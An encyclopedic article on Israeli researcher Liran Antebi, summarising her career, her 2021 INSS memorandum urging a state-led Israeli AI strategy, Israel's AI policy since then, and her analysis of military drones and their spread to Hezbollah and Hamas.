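# Liran Antebi on AI, robotics and Israeli national security

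## Who Liran Antebi is and how her work was made

Liran Antebi is an Israeli researcher on military technology. She writes about artificial intelligence (AI), drones and robots, and how a small country with many enemies should use them. She published most of her policy work at the Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), a think tank in Tel Aviv. She used to direct its Advanced Technologies and National Security Program, and people still tend to introduce her as its director. Tel Aviv University, in *Researchers*, lists the INSS post as a past position and describes her as a senior visiting researcher at its Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, which studies technology and security policy. In September 2025 the business newspaper Calcalist, in *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world to put...*, gave her title as vice-president of strategy at Shifters AI, a start-up that builds ground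 robots.

Antebi's change of post matters when reading her work. She wrote her longest statement, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security in Israel* (2021; "the memorandum"), as a think-tank researcher in discussion with members of Israel's security establishment, meaning the Israel Defense Forces (IDF), the Ministry of Defense and the intelligence agencies. Her remarks as an officer of Shifters come from someone whose employer hopes to sell to that establishment.

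### Career

Antebi served as an officer in the Israeli Air Force. According to TPS's *Liran Antebi* (2017), she was by then a major and had done reserve duty since 2004. All her degrees are from Tel Aviv University. Utopia Fest's 2014 biography, *Liran Antebi*, lists a BA in political science and an MA in diplomacy and security studies. She finished her doctorate between 2014 and January 2017.

TPS gives the title of the dissertation as *Robots Warriors in the Service of Democracy*. It is about how military robots affect democracies' use of force in asymmetric conflicts, meaning wars between a state's army and a much weaker opponent, often a non-state armed group. The question has practical importance for Israel because soldiers' deaths hurt an elected government politically, and sending robots in first may reduce that damage.

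As a doctoral student, she was a Neubauer research associate at INSS in 2013 and 2014 and ran its program on technological forecasting. Calcalist also credits her with leading a 2013 international project on the use of unmanned vehicles and calls the project the first of its kind. By 2017 she was a research fellow at INSS and taught courses at the university on the "revolution in military affairs", the idea that new technology occasionally changes how wars are fought. She later became director of the advanced technologies program.

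Antebi also took part in the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons (IPRAW), a group of experts that worked on guidelines for AI in armed systems. Tel Aviv University says the panel did this in cooperation with the United Nations. She also consults for clients including Israel's Ministry of Economy and technology start-ups. The university's page is the only source for both roles. Such pages usually print what the researcher supplies, so this one is good evidence that she did the work, but not of how important it was.

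Shifters belongs to the latest part of Antebi's career. Ofer Balin and Asaf Tzafrak founded the company in 2023. It has 20 employees and makes four-legged robots for reconnaissance and intelligence gathering, with a smaller civilian business in inspecting infrastructure and farms, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's *Shifters Robotic Systems Ltd*. In June 2026 it raised $10.2 million, bringing its total funding to $15 million. Techtime reported in *Shifters Raises $10.2 Million* (2026) that the company was already working with the Ministry of Defense and its Directorate of Defense Research and Development. Shifters plans to spend the money on developing AI, preparing to manufacture, and expanding in the United States, Europe and the Middle East, according to Ynetnews's *Shifters raises $10.2 million to put AI-powered robots on the front lines*.

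None of this can have influenced the memorandum, which is two years older than the company, but it may have influenced her later remarks. At the 2025 conference she told the audience that ground robots were still rare on battlefields but that this was about to change, and that ground forces were eager to have them. She may well be right, but a strategy executive at a ground-robot company would also want the audience to believe this, and a listener who thought she was a think-tank director would have no reason to discount it.

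### How the memorandum was made

Antebi's memorandum first appeared in Hebrew in September 2020 as INSS Memorandum No. 205. The English edition followed under the same title in February 2021 as No. 207. The memorandum therefore covers the technology only up to about 2020.

Antebi set out to write a guide to AI for commanders, managers and decision makers, and to recommend a national policy. She openly assumes that AI is a basic capability that Israel needs and must strengthen, and she never examines whether Israel should want it.

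Antebi used policy documents, academic research, interviews with experts, and the conclusions of an expert committee that met for the study. She says the committee's discussions helped shape the study's concept, draw up the list of challenges and work out the recommendations.

In the preface she thanks twelve members by name, and they fall neatly into thirds. Four held government or military posts at the time:

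- Lt. Col. Chen Weitz, chief data officer of the IDF's telecommunications branch
- Lt. Col. Eran Dahan, head of AI at the Administration for the Development of Weapons and Technological Infrastructure
- Elisha Stoin, head of horizon scanning at the Ministry of Intelligence
- the head of the data science group in the Prime Minister's Office, who appears only as "Mr. Tal"

Four more came from INSS, including two reserve brigadier generals and an intern. The remaining four were an AI consultant, the head of AI at the company Matrix, a reserve colonel who had worked in the IDF's Operations Division, and Gil Baram, then research director of the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop.

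This access let Antebi learn things that an outsider would struggle to find out. She reports that security bodies often erase the data from their sensors because storage is scarce and expensive, which leaves little to train an algorithm on. Compartmentalization can keep one part of an organization from using another part's data. Agencies withhold even algorithms and results from one another, for fear that someone might infer the secret data from them. Some relevant bodies had no AI budget at all. These claims are concrete, unflattering and plausible, but most have no footnote, so the reader has to trust people who were in a position to know and cannot tell which person said what.

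The drawback of working with this committee is harder to see. INSS states that it is strictly non-partisan and that the opinions in the memorandum are the author's alone, and Antebi takes sole responsibility for every claim. It is still unclear how much of the text began as the view of officials with budgets to defend. Her recommendations include a dedicated, continuing AI budget and more research inside the defense establishment, so that it doesn't rely on universities alone. The officials on the committee worked for bodies that stood to gain from both. No one is listed as a lawyer, an ethicist or an opponent of military AI, so the committee was unlikely to recommend doing less.

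Still, the memorandum criticizes the security establishment. Antebi calls the security bodies bureaucratic, describes senior officers who do not understand AI and will not act on its output, and complains that procurement is too slow for a start-up to survive. Officials do not usually ask a think tank to publish such criticism, so it would be wrong to read the memorandum as their publicity. Her access probably made her a sharp critic of how Israel was pursuing military AI, and left her with few people to argue with about whether and how far it should do so.

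In the memorandum, Antebi describes a "double-feeding" of people between the IDF and industry. Conscripts learn a technology during their service, take that knowledge to a company, and bring what they learn there back on reserve duty. She counts this among Israel's main strengths. Her own career followed a version of this path, from the Air Force through reserve service and policy research to a robotics firm. In such a small country, it may be hard to find an expert on military technology without such ties. They are worth knowing about but don't justify dismissing the expert.

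The administration where Dahan ran the AI work, usually called the Directorate of Defense Research and Development in English, now works with Shifters. This is one link between the two halves of Antebi's career.

### The National Initiative of 2020

Another group was working on the same problem in the same months. Isaac Ben-Israel, the head of the Yuval Ne'eman Workshop, led the National Initiative for Secured Intelligent Systems. Eviatar Matania co-authored its report, and Leehe Friedman served as coordinator. The special report to the prime minister reached his office in September 2020, the month of Antebi's Hebrew edition. According to Tel Aviv University's *The National Initiative For Secured Intelligent Systems*, the report proposes a strategy to strengthen both Israel's security and its scientific and technological resilience. Much like Antebi's work, it combined the military and civilian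 cases for AI in a single national plan.

The same three people, Ben-Israel, Matania and Friedman, drew heavily on the report a month later for *Harnessing Innovation* (2020), a paper in English for CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee on artificial intelligence. It covers the opportunities and threats AI presents for human rights and ethics, and Israeli policy on the matter at the time.

Antebi now works at the workshop that produced the initiative, but neither her biography there nor her preface to the memorandum gives grounds for crediting her with a part in it. The biography mentions IPRAW, the Ministry of Economy and the start-ups, but not the initiative. She does not refer to it in the preface either, although her acknowledgements there are detailed enough to include the copy editor.

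There was at least one link in the other direction, through Baram, who sat on Antebi's committee while directing research at Ben-Israel's workshop. The two reports that called for a national AI strategy in the same month came out of the same small circle in the same city, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks.

### Israel's security concept

Antebi had no official doctrine to work from because Israel, unlike many countries, has never had a written security strategy approved by its government or its parliament, the Knesset. Its guiding ideas, which go back in part to its first prime minister, David Ben-Gurion, are that a country short of people and natural resources must make up for it with the quality of its people and its technology.

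The concept now has four pillars. Deterrence means persuading an enemy that attacking would do it more harm than good. Early warning means learning of an attack in time to prepare for it. Decisive defeat means winning clearly once a war has begun. Defense, which was added later, means stopping attacks that happen anyway, above all rockets and missiles aimed at civilians.

The closest thing to an official text is the report of a government committee led by Dan Meridor, which presented its conclusions in 2006. Much of it is still secret. Shaul Mofaz, then minister of defense, adopted the report and the state carried out parts of it, but no cabinet ever approved it. It sets four national goals: the survival of the state and the safety of its territory and people, its character as a Jewish and democratic state, its social and economic strength, and its standing abroad together with peace with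 its neighbours. Meridor and Ron Eldadi reviewed the report ten years later. They thought its central judgment, that an attack by regular armies was unlikely, still held, but that cyber warfare had become far more important than the committee had foreseen.

Antebi fully applies this broad idea of security. If economic strength is a national goal, a thriving AI industry is itself a security asset, and unemployment or inequality caused by automation is a security problem. The memorandum on national security therefore includes pages on the job market.

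She holds that AI could help with each of the four pillars, but she gives specific examples for only two. Air defense systems that use AI serve defense, and AI in military intelligence and telecommunications serves early warning. For deterrence and decisive defeat, she says only that technological superiority matters and that AI is central to it.

### Terms

Antebi spends several pages defining AI. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, called it the science of making machines do things that would take intelligence if people did them. She finds this broad enough but objects that nobody has defined intelligence. The five-part definition in the US defense budget law for 2019 is too long and technical for her readers. She prefers the definition used by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, which is the "programmed ability to process information". She concedes that this covers nearly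 every computer, so she narrows it to the use of information and computer systems either to show behavior that looks intelligent or to create new knowledge and insights.

This is only adequate for a policy paper. The first half reintroduces the word she wanted to avoid, and the second seems broad enough to include a spreadsheet that calculates a new average.

Most of the AI Antebi has in mind is machine learning, in which a program derives statistical rules from examples instead of following rules written by experts, as older software did. Deep learning does this with many layers of artificial neurons. Antebi gives the example of a network that takes a photograph of a warplane, detects features such as a double tail and twin engines, and rates the object as an F-15 (98 percent), a MiG-29 (50 percent), a bird (10 percent) or Superman (2 percent). The user sees the photograph and the scores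 but not how the network got from one to the other, which is why systems that cannot explain their results are called "black boxes".

All of this is narrow AI, built for particular tasks. Antebi uses "general AI" to mean a system with human-level ability across a wide range of tasks. No such system existed when she wrote, and she noted that experts disagreed on whether one would arrive within two decades. Generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, became a mass product only after the memorandum. She covers its forerunners under language processing and "deep fakes", which are fake videos that look real.

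An unmanned aerial vehicle (UAV, or drone) is an aircraft with no one on board. A person may fly it remotely or its own software may fly it, so not every UAV is autonomous. Antebi defines an autonomous weapon system as one capable of a lethal action without direct human input, and warns that others define it differently. States have argued over the matter since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Because her definition is based on capability, she counts Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down rockets, among the autonomous systems already in service, even though Israel decided on principle to require a human operator. This arrangement, in which a system cannot act until a person approves, is called having a human in the loop.

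Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Antebi's example is software that detects inappropriate objects in YouTube videos and can just as easily detect weapons in security footage. Being dual-use also means that non-state actors, armed groups such as Hezbollah and Hamas that are not the army of any state, can obtain the technology. A power multiplier is a technology that makes existing strengths more effective, as she hopes AI will do for Israel's drones and cyber forces.

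Finally, she fears hyperwar if both sides automate. Soldiers learn to think of combat as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, and the side that completes it faster has the advantage. Once machines make the decisions, the cycle takes almost no time, and events may move too fast for the people who are supposed to control them.

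## The case for a state-led Israeli AI strategy

Antebi's main proposal is that the Israeli government adopt a national AI strategy, create a body to run it and give it a dedicated, continuing budget. Her argument, which runs through several chapters of the memorandum, is roughly that Israel's security depends on technology because the country is small and has few natural resources, that AI improves this technology, and that Israel's rivals are investing in AI. She concludes that the state must step in because private companies will not supply everything the security establishment needs.

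### The argument

Antebi notes that, apart from some gas, Israel's economy depends on its high-tech industry, arms exports and a few other narrow fields. If Israeli technology declined, the economy and the army would both suffer.

She also argues that AI should matter more to Israel than to most countries. States with large, productive populations have usually been stronger because they can mobilize more soldiers and pay for more weapons. If machines do more of the fighting and analysis, a country with few people can become more powerful than its size suggests. This seems right, though it applies equally to any other small country that can afford the machines.

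Antebi had little public evidence when she wrote that AI could strengthen each pillar of Israel's security concept. There is more now, at least for early warning and defense. Ynet's *The bots struck at dawn* reports that missile alerts came earlier and predicted the point of impact far more precisely in Israel's second war with Iran than in the first, eight months before, because the air defense system now used AI and supercomputers to process its data. In CTech's *From drones to warnings* (2026), a senior military official credits AI with targeted warnings to units in the field that prevented damage in at least two cases. The army's wartime claims about its own systems deserve some skepticism, but civilians could judge the missile alerts for themselves.

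To support the claim that rivals are investing in AI, Antebi cites both the Pentagon's plan to spend $2 billion on AI projects between 2018 and 2023 and estimates that China would invest up to $150 billion, though nobody knew how much of that would come from the government. Iran ranked ninth in the world for the number of AI publications in 2018, and Israel ranked 46th. The Iranian figure is the most alarming of these but probably the least informative, because Iran has roughly nine times as many people as Israel and the number of papers a country publishes is a poor measure of its military capability.

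Antebi's reasons for a state strategy, rather than leaving AI to "market forces alone", are mostly about defense. Security agencies hold classified data that they are not allowed to put on a commercial cloud, so they can't rent computing power as a bank would. Intelligence analysts may have only a few pictures of something important, too few to train an algorithm on. Some research matters to hardly anyone outside national security, so no company will pay for it.

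These are good reasons for the state to fund military AI, but much weaker reasons for it to manage AI in the rest of the economy. For that, Antebi relies on the example of cyber security, which Israel runs through a national authority, and on the fact that most leading countries have national AI plans. But having a plan proves little. Russia was drafting one in 2019, when its government was investing about $12.5 million in AI by the estimate she cites.

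### How people and ideas move around

Antebi thinks Israel can compete with much larger countries because its army, companies and universities have unusually close ties. In most countries, she says, universities supply industry with graduates and knowledge, the defense establishment gives industry projects and money, and industry sells weapons in return. The army and universities in those countries have little direct contact.

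In Israel, conscription brings the universities into the "double-feeding" between army and industry. The army picks talented school leavers for technology units such as Unit 8200, part of military intelligence, and gives them training and serious problems to work on. Afterwards they enter university ahead of other students, join a company or start one. The army also funds and takes part in university research. Distances are short, ranks matter less than elsewhere, and a developer can often reach a senior officer directly. Antebi contrasts this with the United States, where Silicon Valley is far from Washington and protests by Google employees led the company to drop a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone video.

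The number of Israeli companies working on AI rose from 512 in 2014 to 1,150 in 2018, when they raised about $2.25 billion.

However, the system worked best when the army was ahead of everyone else. Antebi herself says that companies now do most of the development and the army adapts their products. A conscript who learns AI in the army may then have little to teach a future employer. Speakers at a July 2023 INSS conference on generative AI said that the army, including Unit 8200, was not at the forefront of AI as it had been in cyber, and did not train AI specialists whose knowledge was useful in civilian life (INSS, 2023). This is a serious problem for Antebi's argument because it weakens both the advantage she most relies on and the comparison with cyber.

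### What she recommends

The memorandum ends with 41 recommendations in seven groups:

- On organization, the government should adopt a national strategy and create a body to manage it. A multi-year program on the cyber model would decide how to divide money and people. The IDF should adopt structures that can change as fast as the technology does.
- In research and development, Israel should first add AI to things it already does well, such as drones. It should also develop ways to attack and defend against enemy AI, and Hebrew language processing, including software that turns speech into text, because the security establishment works in Hebrew. Until AI is more reliable, tools that help people should come before tools that replace them.
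- On budgets and infrastructure, the state should provide hardware, cloud services and connections for classified work. It should also decide which areas are too big for Israel and work on those with companies, Israeli or foreign.
- The security agencies should have a shared personnel policy, with common job definitions and training, transfers between agencies, and money to keep good people. Commanders without a technical background should learn what AI can and can't do.
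- On ethics, law and safety, Israel should set up bodies to write standards and supervise safety, adopt a code of ethics for military AI and decide which systems must stay under human supervision. Export rules should block harmful sales without crippling the industry.
- To share knowledge, each organization should have a head of data science, and these people should meet in a permanent forum.
- Abroad, Israel should track what others can do, join or lead coalitions, and work out which uses of AI, if any, it wants treaties to limit.

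Antebi calls infrastructure and people the "burning issues", and her chapter on challenges explains why. Israel did not have enough servers and had never built a national computing infrastructure for AI, though it had for other scientific fields. An agency that can't use commercial clouds is limited to the hardware it owns, however good its algorithms are. Companies offer experts better conditions, and secrecy makes it hard for them to move between agencies, which soon limits their career options in government. Both problems take years to fix, and most of the other recommendations are useless without computers and people who can use them.

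Beyond these two, she gives little indication of which of the 41 measures should come first. She says that some need large budgets and others don't, but gives no cost or deadline for any of them.

### The case for relying on industry and foreign partners

The memorandum is inconsistent about how good Israel is at AI. Antebi writes in Chapter Nine that Israel does not seem to have any special advantages in the field, but in the conclusion she writes that it has a relative advantage. She probably means that Israel is good at skills that support AI, such as founding companies, handling data and getting soldiers and engineers to cooperate. Her praise for Israeli hardware is also consistent with the shortage of servers, since a country can design good chips and still own too few computers. But if Israel's advantage is in these supporting skills, it should put AI into its drones and cyber systems,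 as she recommends, and be much more modest about leading the world in AI itself.

A critic could go further and say that Israel should leave most of the technology to companies and foreign partners. The first reason is money. Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan*, published in August 2026, reports that the government's new AI directorate wanted up to 100,000 of Nvidia's latest processors. At $135,000 each, they would cost $13.5 billion. Officials were apparently willing to settle for 3,000 to 6,000 and to encourage private firms to buy tens of thousands more, so the state's own plan relies on companies for most of the computing.

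The state also has a poor record of picking projects. It put millions of shekels into a Hebrew language model, then shelved it when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022. Meanwhile, the private sector did well. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts Israel consistently in the world's top ten for private investment and research in AI, and counts about a quarter of the country's high-tech companies as AI companies. Sometimes the state gets in the private sector's way. In 2026 the electricity regulator stopped approving grid connections for data centers for four months, which froze dozens of projects, according to Globes.

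Some of the officials in charge make points similar to those of these critics. The head of the directorate says in JNS's *Israel aims to lead next phase of AI revolution, PMO official says* that the great powers are racing over chips, energy and models, and that Israel's advantage lies in applying AI to real problems. The military official quoted by CTech says that the IDF adapts civilian innovations rather than trying to replicate them.

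The best reply is that a foreign supplier can cut off access. According to Globes, the directorate is discussing an Israeli model partly because foreign companies might deny Israeli institutions access for political reasons. INSS's *Digital Sovereignty* (2026) warns that Israel increasingly depends on foreign-controlled clouds and chip supply chains. Relying on Israeli companies may not help much, because foreign firms buy them. In August 2026 Decart, the latest hope for an Israeli model, was heading for a very large acquisition by Anthropic.

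Still, an Israeli model would run on Nvidia's chips, and the government was then planning to put its supercomputer in another country, so Israel would be paying a great deal for partial independence. Antebi is most persuasive when she argues that the market won't provide classified computing or the people to run it, and the critics have no good answer to this.

### How her view developed

In 2021 Antebi treated general AI as an open question, including whether it would do good or harm. She listed three obstacles: nobody had a good definition or measure of it, scientists did not understand how people learn quickly and generalize, and the hardware was too weak. The second looks much less serious now, because engineers did not need to work out how the brain does this before building chatbots that can discuss almost any subject.

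Antebi warned that a race to build general AI could lead developers to neglect safety, and she thought it would inevitably affect national security. Yet none of her 41 recommendations deals with it. This is a large gap, given that she asks Israel to guard against strategic surprises, although many others left the same gap in 2020.

Antebi wrote her next long treatment with Inbar Dolinko, the research assistant who had managed the memorandum's expert committee. *Embracing the Organized Mess* (Dolinko and Antebi, 2023) is about Israeli defense AI and was written for an observatory at Helmut Schmidt University in Hamburg. Their chapter of the same title appeared in July 2024 in Springer's book *The Very Long Game*.

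The "organized mess" is Israel's habit of developing military AI without a single responsible body, a comprehensive plan or a clear budget. Dolinko and Antebi (2024) attribute it to an informal culture, a preference for letting the market lead and the need to react quickly to threats. They credit it with Israel's fifth place in the 2023 Global AI Index and the army's useful systems in intelligence, logistics and air defense. But they think Israel's lead was shrinking and improvisation might not work as well in future, so they again ask for a national plan, budget and oversight.

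This account treats Israel's disorganization more generously than the memorandum does, which makes the conclusion harder to defend. If Israel did so well without a plan, the case for one depends on conditions having changed. The fall in Israel's rankings is some evidence that they have, but other countries were bound to catch up somewhat once they started spending.

The chapter's one concrete point about generative AI is that tools like ChatGPT had made impressive progress in English but much slower progress in Hebrew and Arabic. Israeli intelligence needs both languages, so this point goes beyond the memorandum's recommendation on Hebrew.

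The 2023 INSS conference covered generative AI at much greater length, including fake videos, worker retraining and a possible "Manhattan Project" for Israeli AI. Tamir Hayman, the managing director of INSS, closed it by calling for a government strategy and a national plan. His proposal is very close to Antebi's position, but the conference summary has no named author and doesn't mention her taking part. INSS lists her memorandum only as further reading, so the conference's conclusions are not evidence of what she thought.

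At Calcalist's AI conference in 2025, Antebi asked whether AI is a superweapon and answered "Yes and no," according to CTech's *The IDF was among the first militaries in the world*. For the "yes", she cited the IDF's statement that in its 2021 operation in Gaza it had produced 200 quality targets in 12 days, work that used to take a year. That figure measures speed, not how many of the targets were correct. For the "no", she said that people still have an important role "for now" in adding value and combining different systems.

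Antebi later compared AI with nuclear weapons, which were a visible threat and created decades of mutual fear that prevented full-scale war. AI is spread out, has civilian uses and changes quickly. Her comparison gives a good reason to doubt the hope, which she had passed on in the memorandum, that AI might bring stability through deterrence, since it is hard to be deterred by something you can't see or count.

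### What Israel has done since 2021

Israel has since adopted several measures that resemble Antebi's recommendations. Other committees, including the National Initiative, were proposing similar measures at the time, so her recommendations may not have led to them.

The civilian program came first. A November 2024 audit by Israel's State Comptroller dates its first phase to August 2021 and its second, worth up to 500 million shekels, to February 2023. Telem, a forum of ministries and research funders, ran the program with about 1 billion shekels for 2021 to 2026. It began with infrastructure and included Hebrew language processing, both of which Antebi had asked for, and it also covered Arabic. Yet in April 2025, nearly four years after the first phase began, the Israel Innovation Authority still listed shortages of AI experts and computing power among the country's main challenges.

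In September 2025 the government set up the national body that became the National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office. Its initial budget was 120 million shekels, about $36 million, for 2025 and 2026, according to Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025). CTech's *Netanyahu's office takes direct control of Israel's AI policy* reported that the office then appointed Erez Askal, a reserve brigadier general, as the directorate's head without a public tender. In June 2026 the government approved a national plan whose aims include technological independence and national resilience, according to JNS's *Israel approves national AI plan to become technology powerhouse*.

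On paper this is what Antebi wanted, but Globes found the plan thin. It offered eighth and ninth graders 30 hours of AI lessons a year and included a scheme to bring 100 scientists home, of whom three had agreed to come. The directorate had about 20 staff and a 2026 budget of 3 billion shekels, with no public breakdown. Jacob Nagel, whom Netanyahu had asked to plan the directorate, had earlier proposed 25 billion shekels over five years and 60,000 processors. The country's only civilian supercomputer had about 4,000. Antebi wanted a central body to prevent duplication, but the directorate was seeking a quantum computer while the Innovation Authority was already seeking its own, with little coordination between them.

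Globes counts this as the fourth national plan since 2019. The first failed amid repeated elections, and Dolinko and Antebi note that Israel went three years without an approved state budget. Hayman said in 2023 that AI infrastructure needs long-term planning and stable government, and that Israel has trouble with both. A state-led strategy is vulnerable to this instability, and Antebi's recommendations don't address the problem. The latest step came in November 2026, when the directorate's head launched an institute to work on nine national challenges, including health, education and the aging population. According to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026), it is supposed to complete five missions within a year.

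The military side has moved faster. On January 1, 2025, the Ministry of Defense announced an AI and Autonomy Administration to centralize research and development for all branches of the military (*Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration*, 2025). In December 2025, the IDF created an AI division, drawing on lessons from its first war with Iran. According to CTech, the division combines several computing units, an AI center and a software school, and was supplying systems to the Air Force and the Home Front Command within months. These changes fit Antebi's calls for shared structures and less duplication quite well, although she asked for one central AI body and Israel now has at least three.

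It is much harder to tell whether the security agencies have the classified computing power she considered urgent, or whether their experts can now move between agencies. The civilian program leaves defense to other bodies, which publish very little.

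## Military robots and the spread of drones to armed groups

Antebi wants Israel to put AI into its drones first because the country already builds and flies them well. She was writing about drones years before the memorandum, and in most of those articles she also warns that falling prices help Hezbollah and Hamas buy drones, as well as armies.

### Israel's head start

Antebi writes that Israel began using drones for photography in the 1960s and 1970s, and used them to deceive the enemy and gather intelligence at the start of the 1982 Lebanon war. Her main evidence of Israeli strength comes from the 2006 war against Hezbollah. In *Who Will Stop the Robots?* (2013), she writes that Israeli UAVs flew 15,000 hours in that war and crewed combat aircraft flew 12,000. In *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in Asymmetric Warfare* (2017), she puts the UAV figure at about 16,000 hours, with about 21 UAVs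 in the air at any time, and says it was the first war in which drones flew more hours than fighter jets.

Drones spent much of that flying time hunting rocket launchers. They circled over the areas Hezbollah fired from to find launchers before or just after they fired, so that precision weapons could destroy them before they moved. Antebi credits this method with destroying more than ninety mobile launchers and another thirty launch tubes, but Hezbollah kept firing rockets until the war ended. The flight hours show how heavily Israel relied on drones but are weak evidence of how much the drones achieved.

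Antebi's *Global Changes in the Proliferation of Armed UAVs* (2018) reports that Israel exported $4.62 billion worth of UAVs between 2005 and 2013, more than any other country, and that they at one point made up about a tenth of its defense exports. The Israeli market is too small to support the arms industry, so foreign sales help pay for new systems. Antebi also values the diplomatic influence that sales bring. In her example, Israel sold UAVs to Russia and expected Russia, in return, not to sell S-300 air defense missiles to Iran. Russia delivered the missiles in 2016 anyway, so it is not the best example. IISS (2026), a London institute for military research, still ranks Israel as the most advanced UAV manufacturer in the Middle East.

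Israel was also early to build loitering munitions, which are a cross between a drone and a missile. The weapon flies to an area, circles while it looks for a target, then dives into it and explodes. Antebi's examples are the Harpy NG and the Harop, both made by Israel Aerospace Industries. She says loitering munitions need very little human intervention, and some need none.

AI could multiply this strength mainly by reducing the number of people each drone needs. Normally one person flies the aircraft and another watches the video. Software that searches the video for targets frees the analysts, and software that flies the aircraft lets one operator control many of them, a saving Antebi predicted in 2013. In a swarm, many machines exchange information and coordinate their actions as the situation changes, and AI does work that would overwhelm human controllers.

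### What she predicted

Antebi led an INSS project on unmanned systems in 2013, from which she estimated that such systems would be able to perform 70 to 80 percent of "classic military tasks" within two decades, according to UPI's *Israelis urged to prepare for battlefields dominated by robots* (2014). She expected people to keep fighting in specialized units, doing the jobs that society preferred on moral grounds not to give to machines.

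This forecast runs to about 2034. CTech reported that she went further at Calcalist's 2025 conference, saying that "every known mission can be performed using autonomous vehicles" and that swarms were likely to follow. That is much more than 70 to 80 percent, and it is hard to reconcile with her remark in the same talk that ground robots were still rare on battlefields. Perhaps she meant only that someone has demonstrated a machine for each type of mission, not that an army could rely on one.

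Libel and Boulter (2015), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicles in the Israel Defense Forces*, doubted that Israel's dependence on drones would spread to the rest of its military. In 2013 Antebi explained why ground robots lagged behind aircraft. They have trouble with unfamiliar terrain, especially sudden drops, and they have to work alongside soldiers and civilians, whom an aircraft can fly over. She now believes the machines are improving quickly. The Israeli army has since used bulldozers in Gaza that people drive remotely, which is better evidence of the army's interest in unmanned vehicles than of working autonomy on the ground. Small drones have spread faster, and in 2025 the Defense Ministry ordered about 5,000 for the ground forces from the Israeli firm XTEND.

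Her forecasts about cost and suppliers have proved more accurate. In *Changing Trends in Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2014), Antebi noted that the number of countries operating UAVs had grown from 40 in 2005 to over 70 in 2011, and that by mid-2012 almost 50 countries were making some 900 types. She expected the spread to continue because components were getting cheaper, buyers could order them over the internet, and lawmakers could not keep up. Among the new exporters, she worried most about China, because it had not joined the agreements that restrict drone sales and could supply countries that the United States and Israel refused. By 2018 China had approved exports to ten countries, and its CH-5 cost about half as much as an American Predator.

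Antebi was less accurate about which countries would become important drone suppliers. The 2018 article names China, Iran and Russia as new exporters and lists India, Pakistan, South Africa, Venezuela and Ukraine among the newer manufacturers. Turkey is in neither group, although IISS now rates Turkish drones above Iran's. Russia, which the article named as an exporter, later bought Iranian drones for its war in Ukraine.

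### How armed groups got drones, and what they gain

Iran supplied Hezbollah with a fleet of about 200 drones, according to Antebi's articles of 2014 and 2017, and the group could also buy civilian models and convert them. Hamas had less help, and in 2012 Israel destroyed at least one of its projects to build a military UAV. In 2013 Antebi wrote that armed groups no longer needed a sponsor for simpler drones, because anyone could buy drones and parts online for a few hundred dollars. In *Controlling Robots*, an article from about the same time, she added that autonomy would be even easier to obtain than hardware because much of it is software, which people can copy or steal.

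*Israel Faces Growing Enemy Drone Threat* (Lappin, 2017) quotes another Israeli specialist, Tal Inbar, on the accuracy of Chinese commercial drones and on how two or three could close Ben Gurion Airport just by landing there.

Antebi analyzed what the weaker side gains from drones. A group without an air force can use them to see over the next hill, send the pictures to its fighters' phones and correct the aim of its rockets. It can also attack without admitting responsibility. A drone that reaches an Israeli town may do little damage and still frighten people, and Antebi thought a single success of this kind could matter a great deal to an organization that considers it a victory not to be defeated. She also took seriously Hezbollah's threats against gas rigs and the ammonia stores in Haifa, where one explosive drone could cause a catastrophe.

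Israel's air defenses were poorly suited to stopping small drones. Radar has trouble detecting small objects that fly low, and fighter jets need several minutes to arrive. Antebi recommended better detection and systems to tell hostile drones from friendly ones. She wanted ground troops and ships to have their own defenses, since the air force could not be expected to shoot down every small drone. Where possible, she wanted Israel to jam a drone's signals or take control of it and land it, which is cheaper than firing a missile and safer for people below. She also advised the army to study cheap civilian drones for weak points, and the intelligence agencies to track sales of their components.

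Antebi was fairly optimistic about the spread of drones to armed groups. In 2017 she wrote that Israel could cope with Hezbollah's drone force even if it kept growing.

### What happened from 2023 onward

On October 7, 2023, Hamas used small, cheap drones to drop explosives on cameras, communications towers and remotely operated guns along the Gaza border, which helped to disable Israel's defenses there. Ten years earlier, Antebi had mentioned that Israel already used unmanned vehicles to patrol the border fence. Her general warning about drones spreading to armed groups had been right, but she had written much more about Hezbollah than Hamas, and her sharpest criticism came only after October 7. In May 2024, she wrote in INSS's *The Escalation in the Drone War between Hezbollah and Israel* that Israel's weak response to small drones had given Hamas freedom to use them along the border before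 the attack.

The same article lacks the optimism of 2017. Hezbollah had hit the Northern Command base in Safed and a large radar balloon near the Golani Junction, and on May 16 it used a missile-carrying drone against Israel for the first time. Antebi concluded that Israel's mix of missiles, jets and jamming was not enough, and that missiles were too expensive to use against large groups of drones. Three months earlier, her INSS colleague Kalisky (2024) had written in *Attacking, Committing Suicide, and Gathering Intelligence* that Israel's air defense "copes well" with Hezbollah's UAVs, though they sometimes deceived it. Later events supported Antebi's conclusion. After a drone hit an army mess hall that October, Ran Kochav, a former commander of Israel's air defenses, said that Israel had concentrated on rockets and missiles for years and had not treated drones as a top priority, according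 to ABC News' *Israel faces a fierce and evasive foe in Hezbollah's drones*.

Antebi made her best forecast in that 2024 article, when she told the army to prepare for large numbers of first-person-view (FPV) drones. These are small aircraft that a pilot steers into the target using the onboard camera. Russia and Ukraine were already using them in huge numbers. Hezbollah began to fly them the next month, though only on a small scale until after the fighting of autumn 2024.

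The Israeli army did not prepare in time for Hezbollah's first-person-view (FPV) drones. On April 26, 2026, one killed a soldier who was helping to repair a tank in southern Lebanon, the first fatal FPV strike on Israeli forces. Fabian (2026) reports in *Fatal Hezbollah attack exposes gaps in IDF preparedness for first-person view drones* that the Defense Ministry had asked companies for ways to stop the latest version only two weeks earlier. Crissy (2026) reports in *Israel tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah FPV drones still threaten troops* that by August Israel had tested over 100 countermeasures, but Hezbollah was still wounding soldiers with drones that reportedly cost $300 to $400 each.

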